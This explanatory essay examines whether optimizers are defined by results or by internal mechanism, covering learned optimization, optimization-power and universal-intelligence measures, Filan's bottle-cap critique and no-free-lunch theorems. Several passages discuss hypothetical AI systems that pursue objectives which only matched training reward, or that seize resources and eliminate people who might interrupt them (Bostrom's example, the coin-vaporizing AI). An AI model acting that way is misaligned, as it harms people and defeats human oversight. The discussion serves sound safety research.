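# Are optimizers defined by what they achieve or by how they work?

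## The two views and what separates them

An optimizer is a system that pushes outcomes towards higher values of some objective. Examples include a solver that finds the cheapest delivery route, the procedure that adjusts a neural network until it makes fewer errors, a chess program that plays towards checkmate and, on some accounts, natural selection and human beings. AI safety researchers use the term often because much of their worry is about systems that pursue the wrong objective very well. They disagree about what makes something an optimizer.

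On the behavioural view, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what it does or would do. Only its objective and how effectively it achieves that objective over repeated steps matter, whatever the system is made of. On the mechanistic view, it depends on the algorithm inside, so of two systems with identical results, one may be an optimizer and the other not. The distinction matters because people want to know which AI systems are dangerous, and whether testing a system from the outside is enough to find out.

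### Objectives, options and steps

An optimization problem has a set of options and an objective, which is a function or ordering that determines which options are better. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2023) formulates this as a variable to choose, a function of that variable to minimize, and constraint functions that rule out some choices. The same formulation covers maximization, because maximizing a function is equivalent to minimizing its negative.

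Some problems have a closed-form solution, meaning that algebra gives the best option directly. When there isn't one, people usually use iteration, which makes improvements through repeated steps that each use the results of earlier ones. *IOHprofiler* (2018), which describes a tool for benchmarking iterative methods, says that they work in rounds. Each round evaluates one or more candidates, and the resulting values change how the method generates the next ones. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) divides a round into proposing a candidate, evaluating it, and accepting or rejecting it. The acceptance rule determines which algorithm it is. Hill climbing, for example, accepts only strict improvements and ends at a local optimum, an option that is better than everything near it, though something far away may be better.

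### Four programs with one answer

Suppose the options are the integers from 0 to 7 and the objective is to minimize x² − 6x. The eight values are 0, −5, −8, −9, −8, −5, 0 and 7, so the answer is 3. Here are four programs that find it.

- The exhaustive program computes all eight values and returns the integer with the lowest one.
- The stepping program starts at 0, compares the current value with those of its neighbours, moves to a better neighbour, and stops when there is none.
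- The formula program reads off the coefficients a = 1 and b = −6 and returns −b/2a, which is 3.
- The stored-answer program prints 3. It never reads the objective.

Only the stepping program iterates in the full sense. The exhaustive program also loops, but what it has found so far doesn't affect which integer it checks next. Someone who sees only the output on this one problem can't tell the four apart.

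Now change the objective, first to x² − 10x and then to (x − 5)⁴. The right answer is 5 in both cases.

| Program | x² − 6x | x² − 10x | (x − 5)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stepping | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Formula | 3 | 5 | no valid answer |
| Stored answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The formula −b/2a works only for quadratics, and (x − 5)⁴ expands to x⁴ − 20x³ + 150x² − 500x + 625. A version of the formula program that doesn't check whether the function is quadratic might use the 150 and the −500, compute 1.67 and round it to 2. That scores 81, while the stored 3 scores 16, so a program that uses some real mathematics can do worse than one that returns a constant.

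The exhaustive and stepping programs also return different answers on an objective with two valleys, such as one whose values for 0 to 7 are 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0, 1. The stepping program moves from 0 to 1 and stops there, at a local optimum, while the exhaustive program finds the true minimum at 6.

The number of steps allowed also matters. If each program can evaluate x² − 10x only four times, the exhaustive program, working upwards from 0, tries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the best of those is 3. The stepping program also reaches 3. Both do as well as the stored answer, and the formula program, which needs no evaluations, does better than all three. Effectiveness is therefore how well a system scores on an objective over a stated range of conditions and within a stated number of steps, and calling one program "more effective" than another has no definite meaning unless these are specified.

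A programmer wrote each of these programs and can tell which is which, but this isn't true of a trained model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how people usually specify an objective and a learning algorithm, which then sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. If x² − 6x were the only problem in training, the learning algorithm could produce something like any of the four programs, since all of them score perfectly on it. Giving the model x² − 10x afterwards would be a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later encounters.

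When the trained model acts in an environment, researchers usually describe it by its policy, the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The stepping program has a simple policy that uses the values at its current and neighboring positions to determine whether it goes left, goes right or stops. A language model's policy normally gives probabilities for different actions, because the same model may act differently in the same position.

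### What each side has going for it

The behavioural view draws on the fact that very different mechanisms can realise the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For someone who needs the minimum of a curve with a single valley, and has time to wait, it doesn't matter whether a method checks every point or steps downhill. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the point with a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The search may look the same across systems that implement it in radically different ways, and even one system may contain several algorithms for it. A definition tied to one of those algorithms would exclude the others, even though someone watching the maze might see no difference between them.

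Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two synthetic classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals have no unique signature in the weights, but it is fairly thin evidence for so broad a conclusion. They grant that the classifier may be at fault, and raw weights are hard to interpret because reordering the hidden units in a network changes the list of weights without changing the network's behaviour. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internals, because each measurement reflects the fit between a system and the formal model someone has chosen for it.

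A behavioural definition also does not depend on psychology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes towards specific targets despite obstacles. A chess program qualifies if it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays, regardless of whether it "wants" to win.

The mechanistic view starts from the other lesson of the four programs, that programs with the same results so far can later diverge. The program with the stored answer and the exhaustive search always give the same output on x² − 6x, but reading their code quickly shows the difference. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by an internal search for high-scoring options, and they hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour.

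Their thought experiment is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, or it may head just as competently for the red objects. This supports slightly less than their definition needs, because both versions of the agent might run the same search with different objectives, or neither might run a search at all. It does support the claim that the agent's behavior in the new maze depends on something inside it that the training results don't reveal.

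In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of this problem in a real system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Then they removed the door, which left the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Its perfect success rate with the door in place did not reveal this tendency to go for the key even when it was useless.

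Testing on a new grid revealed the pull, though, without any inspection of the internals. Critics sometimes overlook that the behavioural view, in its full form, covers everything a system would do in all conditions, not just what someone has seen it do. On that reading, the stored-answer program was never equivalent to the others, because it would have printed 3 for any objective. The four programs therefore count against treating a short list of successes as the complete behaviour, but not against the behavioural view itself.

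### Meaning, evidence and harm

Much of the argument conflates three questions: what the word "optimizer" means, what evidence shows that something is one, and which facts about it predict harm. A person can consistently take the behavioural view on one question and the mechanistic view on another.

The two views differ in what they mean by "optimizer". Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguishes a system that runs an optimization algorithm from a system that pushes its environment in some direction. A solver for linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) runs an optimization algorithm, but its output doesn't steer anything unless someone wires it up in a rather creative way. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error and stores what it has learned in a table, does come to steer its environment, but on Skalse's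 account it runs no optimization algorithm internally. One could object that picking the best entry in a table is itself a very small search. A commenter on the essay reserves "optimizer" for the algorithmic sense because he generally finds mechanistic definitions more useful. That is a fair reason for choosing a definition, but it doesn't establish a fact about optimizers. There is also no agreed threshold for being an optimizer. When someone on the discussion forum LessWrong asked *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, the answer was that this is more or less an open research question, and that systems can be more or less optimizer-like.

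What defines an optimizer is a separate question from how to recognize one. Three well-chosen test problems can distinguish the four programs by their outputs alone: x² − 10x exposes the stored answer, (x − 5)⁴ exposes the formula, and the objective with two valleys separates stepping from exhaustive checking. This works because there are only four candidates. Nobody has such a list for a trained model, and a large enough table of stored answers could pass any finite set of tests, a possibility philosophers have used in an argument about minds. Adam Shimi had earlier defended a purely behavioural account of goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he still treats goal-directedness as a matter of behaviour, but thinks that checking a system for it probably requires knowledge of the system's structure, since there may be no other tractable way to find out what the system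 will do. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable.

If the programs' output set the flow of a drug pump, either program could harm a patient. If the right setting changed from 3 to 5, the stored-answer program would still return 3 and harm the patient without optimizing anything. If someone gave the exhaustive program the wrong objective, it would harm the patient because its search succeeded at that objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for both kinds of case: a decision rule that ignores human interests can do damage without malice, but misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure can do damage in other ways.

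Switching between the claims mid-argument can produce a bad argument about danger. Skalse's example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that begins with software running a sophisticated internal search and ends with a plan to acquire computing power and eliminate people who might interrupt. Skalse finds no explanation of how running a search algorithm leads to steering the world. The same commenter offered part of an explanation. Software that runs a search will not generally turn itself into a system that steers the world, but a training procedure, which modifies the model from outside, could turn it into one.

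It is hard to deny that people *can* usefully understand an optimizer through its objective and its effectiveness. Anyone who knows that the stepping program minimises x² − 10x can predict that it will end at 5 without tracing a single step. The claim that people *must* understand an optimizer this way is much stronger, because it implies that knowing how the system works inside never adds anything. One case in which such knowledge improves a prediction is enough to refute it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes only the weaker claim. Its argument about objectives covers systems whose consequential behaviour "can usefully be understood" in that way, and it does not assume that every AI has a stable objective. The mechanistic view also has weaker and stronger versions. One can accept that looking inside a system often improves predictions about it and still doubt that a system must contain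 a search to be dangerous.

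## Measuring an optimizer by the results it gets

Judging a system by its results requires turning those results into a number. The two best-known proposals are optimization power, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and universal intelligence, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Both score a system by what it achieves, regardless of how it works, and both need inputs that nobody can get just by watching the system.

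### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures how small a target a system has hit. He divides the number of possible outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached by the total number of possible outcomes. Optimization power, in bits, is −log₂ of this fraction.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and 8 of them are at least as good as the one the system reached. That share is 1/128, or 1/2⁷, so the system has exerted 7 bits of optimization. Each additional bit halves the share, so reaching the single best outcome would count as 10 bits, and landing exactly halfway down the ranking would count as 1.

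This measure distinguishes programs only when their results differ. On x² − 6x, all four programs from the previous section get 3 bits, including the one that prints a stored answer. On x² − 10x, the other three get 3 bits again, but the stored-answer program still prints 3 and gets log₂(8/5), about 0.68 bits, because five of the eight integers do at least as well as 3.

Yudkowsky also uses the number of bits as evidence that an optimizer was present. The bits measure how surprising an outcome would be without one, so he takes a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this tests the outcome against only one hypothesis, that there was no optimizer. If every optimizer in some domain were known to reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would count *against* an optimizer, even though chance produces something that good only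 once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because the strength of the evidence also depends on what optimizers would have done.

### What the bits depend on

*Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) describes an optimization process as something that selects some futures from a space of possible ones according to a criterion. Someone has to supply the criterion, the space, and a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be without the system.

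The criterion is a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. If people can choose the ordering after seeing the outcome, the measure is worthless. Any sequence of 30 coin flips has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of occurring, so someone who looks at the flips and then says a mind wanted that sequence can credit the mind with 30 bits of optimization.

The baseline matters just as much. In the case with 1,024 outcomes, suppose one of the best 8 would have come about half the time anyway. Reaching one of them then counts as 1 bit of optimization instead of 7. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes the baseline in the formula as a default distribution, which can describe either what happens if the agent doesn't act or what happens if it takes some default action. These can differ greatly. Letting go of the wheel on a motorway and staying at home are both ways for a driver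 to do nothing, but a crash is much more likely in the first case.

The measure is often explained by saying that a one-in-a-million solution takes a million random tries to match. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what exactly a random try is. He later found a deeper problem with the baseline, which is supposed to describe the world without the system. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists, so comparing outcomes with and without the system requires deciding which details to ignore, and the measure includes no rule for that.

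He illustrated how the choice of space affects the score with an agent that wants to print the smallest non-negative integer it can, and so prints 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same agent scores about 66 bits for still printing 0.

Armstrong also complained that bits measure how rare a solution is, not how good it is. An AI whose plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human plan, but only slightly better, is not one to fear. Some commenters thought this was fine, because if enormous effort brings almost no improvement, the problem just doesn't allow much. That's a fair defence of bits as a measure of selection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much difference the system will make.

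The gap between rarity and value gets worse when results are uncertain. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes with values from 0 to 7. Reaching 7 counts as 3 bits, reaching 6 as 2 and reaching 4 as 1. A system that reaches 4 or 7 with even odds averages 2 bits, the same as one that reaches 6 for certain. If the top value rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble is worth about five trillion on average, but both systems still average 2 bits because the ranking hasn't changed. Judging gambles therefore requires more than a ranking of certain outcomes. It requires a utility function, which specifies how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky suggests that with a utility function, one could ask how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

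### Effort, side effects and luck

One commenter objected to Armstrong that Yudkowsky's formula has no term for time or memory, so exhaustive search gets the highest score. Armstrong replied that resources count indirectly. If someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer than that, the AI scores zero. This reply works only if the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline, rather than to an abstract algorithm. The score also rises with repetition. A solver that always finds the best of eight states earns 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 on two, though its ability hasn't improved, so comparisons have to fix the number of runs.

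The number of bits doesn't measure difficulty either. Toby, a commenter, compared two tasks that each call for ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only the string of all zeros and the string of all ones qualify. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings satisfy the second condition, so it takes fewer bits of optimization, yet producing the song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for a searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. He is right about that, but his reply implies that a task's difficulty depends on the method used, which his measure deliberately leaves out.

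Another commenter's example is a bigger problem for using this score to judge danger. An AI's only goal is that a particular coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power an endless check that the coin is gone. Measured against its goal, the AI has exerted only about 1 bit of optimization, because half of the possible outcomes already satisfied the goal. The score ranks outcomes only by whether the coin lands heads, so it leaves out almost everything that anyone else would mind about this AI.

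Measuring an optimizer by its results counts in full any power that comes from its position. Armstrong observes that a foolish king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and he doesn't consider this a flaw because the aim is to measure how powerful a system actually is. That seems right when the question is about harm, but it means a system's score can change completely when someone gives it a bank password.

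### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the system itself rather than its luck in one situation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they informally define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent can follow any policy, but the environment must be one that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

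They then combine the agent's scores in all of these environments into one sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each additional bit of program length, which builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

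Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 13. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/8,192. An agent that earns half the available reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625. An agent that earns all the reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.00012. This weighting gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and usually repeats that action, ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

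Summing performance across environments also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each note if the player answers "yes". A sensible player soon learns to say "yes" every time, but at the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. Optimization power measured on that game alone would be higher for the less intelligent player, but universal intelligence favours the player who learns, because learning improves results in most simple environments.

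Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out mechanism and call their approach "unabashedly functional". They made the range of environments in their measure as wide as they could. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that a machine with a gigantic table of stored replies could pass for intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter answer that a table with a high enough score would succeed across a huge range of environments, which is what matters to them. They also set no limit on how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. An agent that learns slowly does lose reward, however.

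Universal intelligence needs the same kinds of outside input as optimization power, and *Universal Intelligence* is more explicit about them.

| Input | Optimization power | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as better | A preference ordering over outcomes | The reward each environment gives |
| Baseline or weights | The probability of each outcome without the system | A weight of 2^(−K) for each environment |
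| Space of possibilities | The outcomes someone decides to count | All computable environments with limited total reward |

The weights are the measure's weak point, because the length of the shortest program depends on a reference machine, the idealized computer that the programs run on. Switching machines changes any program's length by at most a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter accept that it can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for capable agents as long as the machine is simple. Hibbard (2008) proves a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure, roughly that no agent beats another on average, and argues that the measure is unbiased only with a constraint on the machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that performance on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, although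 almost all environments are more complex than that. A system that was very capable in one complicated domain and hopeless elsewhere would get a very low score, which is a serious drawback if the domain is, say, breaking into computer networks.

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. They accept this because their aim is to define intelligence, not to build a test for it. They suggest that a practical test could sample environments and weight each by the length of its program.

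### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan attacked a broad family of result-based definitions, in which he included Yudkowsky's and one by Caspar Oesterheld. On these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did some random other thing. His first counterexample is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water:

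1. Without the cap, or with a loose cap or one with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill.
2. With the cap on, the water stays in the bottle much more reliably.
3. By the definition, then, the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle.
4. But the cap is only a rigid object, which somebody who wanted the water to stay put designed.
5. So the definition counts things as optimizers that aren't.

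The first two premises are clearly true, and the third follows from them. The fourth relies on intuition, and a determined defender of the definition could reject it.

Filan himself points out that the cap fails as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's full account. On that account, a system with a high score is an optimizer only if describing it by what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what will happen, and no better description avoids talk of optimization. Yudkowsky says that for a coin that always lands heads, it is enough to say that it always lands heads. Likewise, saying that the cap "aims" to keep water in predicts nothing beyond what a description of its shape and rigidity already predicts.

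One problem with this condition is that the best description of a system depends on who is describing it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans in terms of goals, since it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. One commenter on Filan's essay went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the mind of the observer. He said that bubbles in boiling water grow, split and die much as bacteria do, and that people don't treat them as agents because they understand how bubbles work. Filan replied that he fully understands UCB, an algorithm that chooses among options by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each one's estimated payoff, and it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm. The stepping program from the previous section raises the same problem. Anyone with its code can predict every step, but it would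 be strange if it stopped being an optimizer when they read the code.

Filan's next example, the liver, was meant to be harder to rule out with this condition. If a man's liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given the rest of his body, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. So the liver passes the comparisons with its absence and with random alternatives. Unlike the cap, it is also so complicated that a purely physical description would be very long. Still, Filan says it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of the man's bank balance. It seems better to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

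The liver holds up better as a counterexample than the cap, but it's less clear that it defeats Yudkowsky's full condition. Besides a physical description, there is another alternative to "it maximizes his bank balance". "It keeps his blood in a healthy state" is also short and predicts far more of what the liver does, because a person would need a lot of additional biology to predict bile production from the goal of making money. This description still sounds like optimization, though, so at most it changes the objective from money to health.

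### Three ways to answer Filan

One commenter proposed that an optimizer has to succeed across a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. He imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever people tried. An ordinary cap fails this test because it comes off as soon as someone unscrews it. The liver doesn't qualify as an optimizer of its owner's bank balance, since it does nothing to help if he loses his job or is robbed, but it is a moderately good optimizer of something nearer to health, because it keeps his blood in order through many changes of diet. Alex Flint's answer to the same two examples is similar, and depends on whether a system returns to its target after something pushes it away.

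The difficulty is that this measure requires a way of counting circumstances. Another commenter remarked that in most of the circumstances likely to arise, boulders outperform people at some tasks, presumably including staying in one place for a century. Legg and Hutter's weights are one way of counting, but they are not obviously the right way for bottle caps.

Other replies focused on how a system causes its result. One commenter noted that both examples come from real optimizers with relevant goals, the cap from its designer and the liver from evolution, and suggested calling such things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that evolution would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter replied that the thing must also come causally after the optimizer, and added that mediation matters. The liver affects the bank balance only through health,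 so it is better thought of as a health optimizer. This rules out the bank balance as the liver's objective, but the liver also affects health only through particular chemicals. If mediation always favours the nearer effect, everything becomes an optimizer of its own exact physical effects. The same commenter recognized this problem and wanted to prevent it by penalizing complicated objectives. For the cap, mediation only changes the objective from "water in the bottle" to "a sealed opening", and the cap still counts as an optimizer of that.

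A different causal requirement works better on these two cases. Under it, an optimizer needs some way of sensing the state it affects, at least two things it can do, and a link between what it senses and what it does that tends to raise the objective. The cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to what is in the blood but not to the bank balance. Much of this can be checked from outside by intervening. For example, halving the bank balance overnight would not change how the liver behaves, but changing what is in the blood would. The person who proposed the requirement conceded that bubbles might still qualify if the other directions they could move in count as options, and he was content to leave such cases fuzzy.

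The remaining reply is to accept that the cap and the liver are optimizers, but weak ones, which fits the view that being an optimizer is a matter of degree. If the alternatives are a tight cap, a loose cap and no cap, all equally likely, and only the tight one keeps the water in, the cap scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But if the baseline is a random arrangement of the same plastic, the cap's score is enormous, because hardly any arrangement seals a bottle. The liver scores even higher on that baseline, since almost any other arrangement of its matter would kill its owner. So these objects are weak optimizers only if we choose a baseline that makes them weak, or if we measure the range of conditions in which they succeed.

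Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm. He counts gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts its numbers in the direction that raises the objective fastest, as optimization because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. His counterexamples don't quite establish his conclusion. They refute the simple test of comparing outcomes with and without the system, but a behavioural definition that also covers hostile conditions and interventions classifies both the bottle cap and the bank balance as intuition suggests, without mentioning a search. Filan also had no mechanistic definition to offer, and when he later reviewed his essay he knew of none that met his standard.

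His practical reason for wanting a definition that someone could check against the code is harder to answer. He worried that people might train a controller without realising that it had come to run its own optimization, towards something that merely happened to match the reward in training. Such a definition is partly meant to help people avoid running dangerous optimizers, but a test that exposes a system to many hostile conditions has to run it, at least in simulation, unless someone can work out from its code what it would do.

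## Iterated search described by its inputs and outputs

Filan wanted a definition of "optimizer" that refers to the algorithm inside. The standard mathematical theory of search leaves the inside out. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, define a search algorithm as a function that takes the points tried so far, with their values, and returns a new point to try. After m trials the record is

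dₘ = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₘ, yₘ)

where each y is the objective's value at the point x. The algorithm is whatever function produces xₘ₊₁ from dₘ. Researchers often call this record a trace. A measure of performance may use only the values in the trace, for example the lowest one so far.

### Two programs, one algorithm

Two programs that compute the same function count as one algorithm here, however different their code. The exhaustive and stepping programs from the first section are almost such a pair. Both start at 0 and search the integers up to 7. The stepping program stops at a local optimum, but Wolpert and Macready point out that a programmer can easily extend such a program to jump to an untried point and continue.

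Suppose the stepping program starts at 0 and jumps to the lowest untried integer. Any neighbour of a tried integer is then either already tried or the next one up, so the program tries 0 to 7 in order, whatever the values are. The exhaustive program produces the same trace on every objective, even though it ignores the values and the stepping program compares them at every step. The match depends on the starting point. If the stepping program starts at 4, it tries 3 and 5, and their values determine whether it goes on to 2 or 6.

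The formula program falls outside the definition because it reads the objective's coefficients, which aren't in the trace. Wolpert and Macready exclude the branch-and-bound method for a similar reason, since it relies on the costs of partial solutions.

In other ways the definition is very broad. It includes a program that always moves to the *worst* neighbour and one that tries points in alphabetical order, because both are functions from traces to new points. What counts as improvement depends on the performance measure someone chooses. We can therefore use the theory to compare searchers, but not to decide which of them should be called optimizers.

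### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved that no search algorithm beats another when the comparison covers every possible objective. For any two algorithms A₁ and A₂, and any number of trials m,

Σ P(values | f, m, A₁) = Σ P(values | f, m, A₂)

where the sum runs over all objectives f and "values" is any particular sequence of m results. Each sequence turns up equally often under both algorithms, so any performance measure based on the values has the same average. A program that climbs hills finds high points no faster, on average, than one that descends them.

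The theorem holds when the number of points and the number of possible values are finite, repeat visits to a point don't count as trials, and every objective has the same weight. It covers both randomized and deterministic algorithms.

The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, and two possible values, 0 and 1, where 1 is better, so there are four possible objectives. Each algorithm gets one trial.

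| Objective | "Try a first" gets | "Try b first" gets |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all four | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average without f₃ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The algorithms tie over all four objectives. Removing f₃ leaves the objectives on which b is at least as good as a, and "try b first" then does twice as well as the other algorithm, though neither has changed. Calling one of them more effective is therefore meaningless without specifying the class of objectives.

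Even in larger spaces, learning from earlier trials doesn't help an algorithm over all objectives. Suppose there are three points, a, b and c, and the algorithm has tried a and found the value 1. Four of the eight possible objectives remain. The values at b and c are each 1 in two of them, so the result at a gives no reason to prefer either point. The same is true after every trial in a space of any size.

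Even when two algorithms have the same average performance, Wolpert and Macready describe how one could beat the other badly on a few objectives and lose to it only narrowly on many others. That difference would matter to someone worried about the worst case. The two researchers regarded such head-to-head comparisons as much harder to analyse than averages, and understood very little about them.

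### Which objectives the world supplies

Nobody faces every possible objective with equal probability. Wolpert and Macready therefore let P(f) be the probability that f is the real problem, and calculate expected performance by multiplying P(f) by the algorithm's result on f and summing over all objectives. For "try b first" the results are 0, 1, 0, 1. With weights of 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3, the sum is 2/3, as in the table. Performance depends on how well the algorithm's results match the weights, which describe the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert stresses that the uniform average is a tool for proving things about other distributions and that he never meant it as a claim about the world.

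The theorem holds if and only if any two objectives that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) takes this condition from earlier work by Igel and Toussaint. In the two-point case, f₂ and f₃ must have equal weights, and the weights of f₁ and f₄ make no difference.

Wolpert and Macready call the uniform distribution "typical" in the sense that algorithms are also indistinguishable on average over all distributions. But Lockett (2012), in *General-Purpose Optimization Through Information Maximization*, argues that the theorem holds for very few distributions, and that if it held for all real problems, there could be no predictable physical laws.

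The two-point case suggests that Lockett is right about how rare such distributions are, since hardly any way of assigning weights gives f₂ and f₃ exactly equal weight. But their rarity is of limited help, because someone who knows that f₂ or f₃ is missing, but not which, has no reason to try either point first. If f₂ is missing, "try a first" is the algorithm that gets 2/3. General-purpose search can work in a regular world, as Lockett says, but only if the searcher is suited to that world's particular regularities.

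The condition allows the values already seen to be informative, as long as they never favour one untried point over another. Lockett explains it informally by saying that these values must be useless for predicting any other value, which is too strong if taken literally. If f₂ and f₃ are the only possible objectives, a 0 at a guarantees a 1 at b, yet the theorem still holds.

### A preference for simple objectives

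Everitt and colleagues replace equal weights with the universal distribution, which gives simpler objectives more weight. An objective's weight is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter weight environments in the same way.

This is enough to give some algorithms an advantage. A short program can describe an objective that is 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else, however large the space is. If the 1 is at some other points, the program needs roughly log₂ N bits, where N is the number of points. The two objectives have the same values in a different order but are weighted differently, so the condition for no free lunch fails once the space is large enough.

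The advantage is surprisingly small, though, because of the same kind of objective. In a space of 1,024 points, specifying the position of the 1 takes at most 10 bits on top of a fixed overhead, so all of these objectives are fairly simple. They are also very hard to search, because every trial returns 0 until one hits the right point. If all positions are equally likely, any algorithm needs 512.5 trials on average. The universal distribution always gives these "needle in a haystack" objectives some weight, so the expected number of trials needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the size of the space, whatever the algorithm.

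Everitt and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this result. The constant in one of their bounds could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an optimizer that takes 100 bits to describe, so optimizers could still differ considerably in practice. The result does rule out an easy answer to the question of which objectives to count. Simple objectives are a reasonable choice, but there may be no efficient way to search some of them.

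### Optimizers as points in a space

Lockett takes the input-output description further and treats each optimizer as a table. One column lists every possible history of trials, and the other gives the next point to try. With three points and values of 0 or 1, a complete table might be "start with a; if a gives 0, try b; if a gives 1, try c", since only one point is left for the third trial. There are 12 such tables, because there are three possible first points and, for each of the two results, two possible second points.

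Lockett measures the distance between two optimizers by the number of edits that turn one optimizer's table into the other's. He begins with optimizers that ignore the values and test ten options in a fixed order. There are 3,628,800 of these, and the distance between two of them is the smallest number of swaps that turns one order into the other, which is never more than nine. Whether an optimizer was inspired by evolution, flocking geese or steepest slopes doesn't affect its place in the space, because only its table is used.

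Randomized optimizers are mixtures of the tables. In the two-point case, an optimizer that tries b first with probability p lies on the line between "try a first" and "try b first". Without f₃, its average score is 1/3 + p/3, which is 1/2 when p = 1/2. Lockett extends the construction to infinite search spaces, where the optimizers form a closed convex set in a vector space with well-defined distances and limits.

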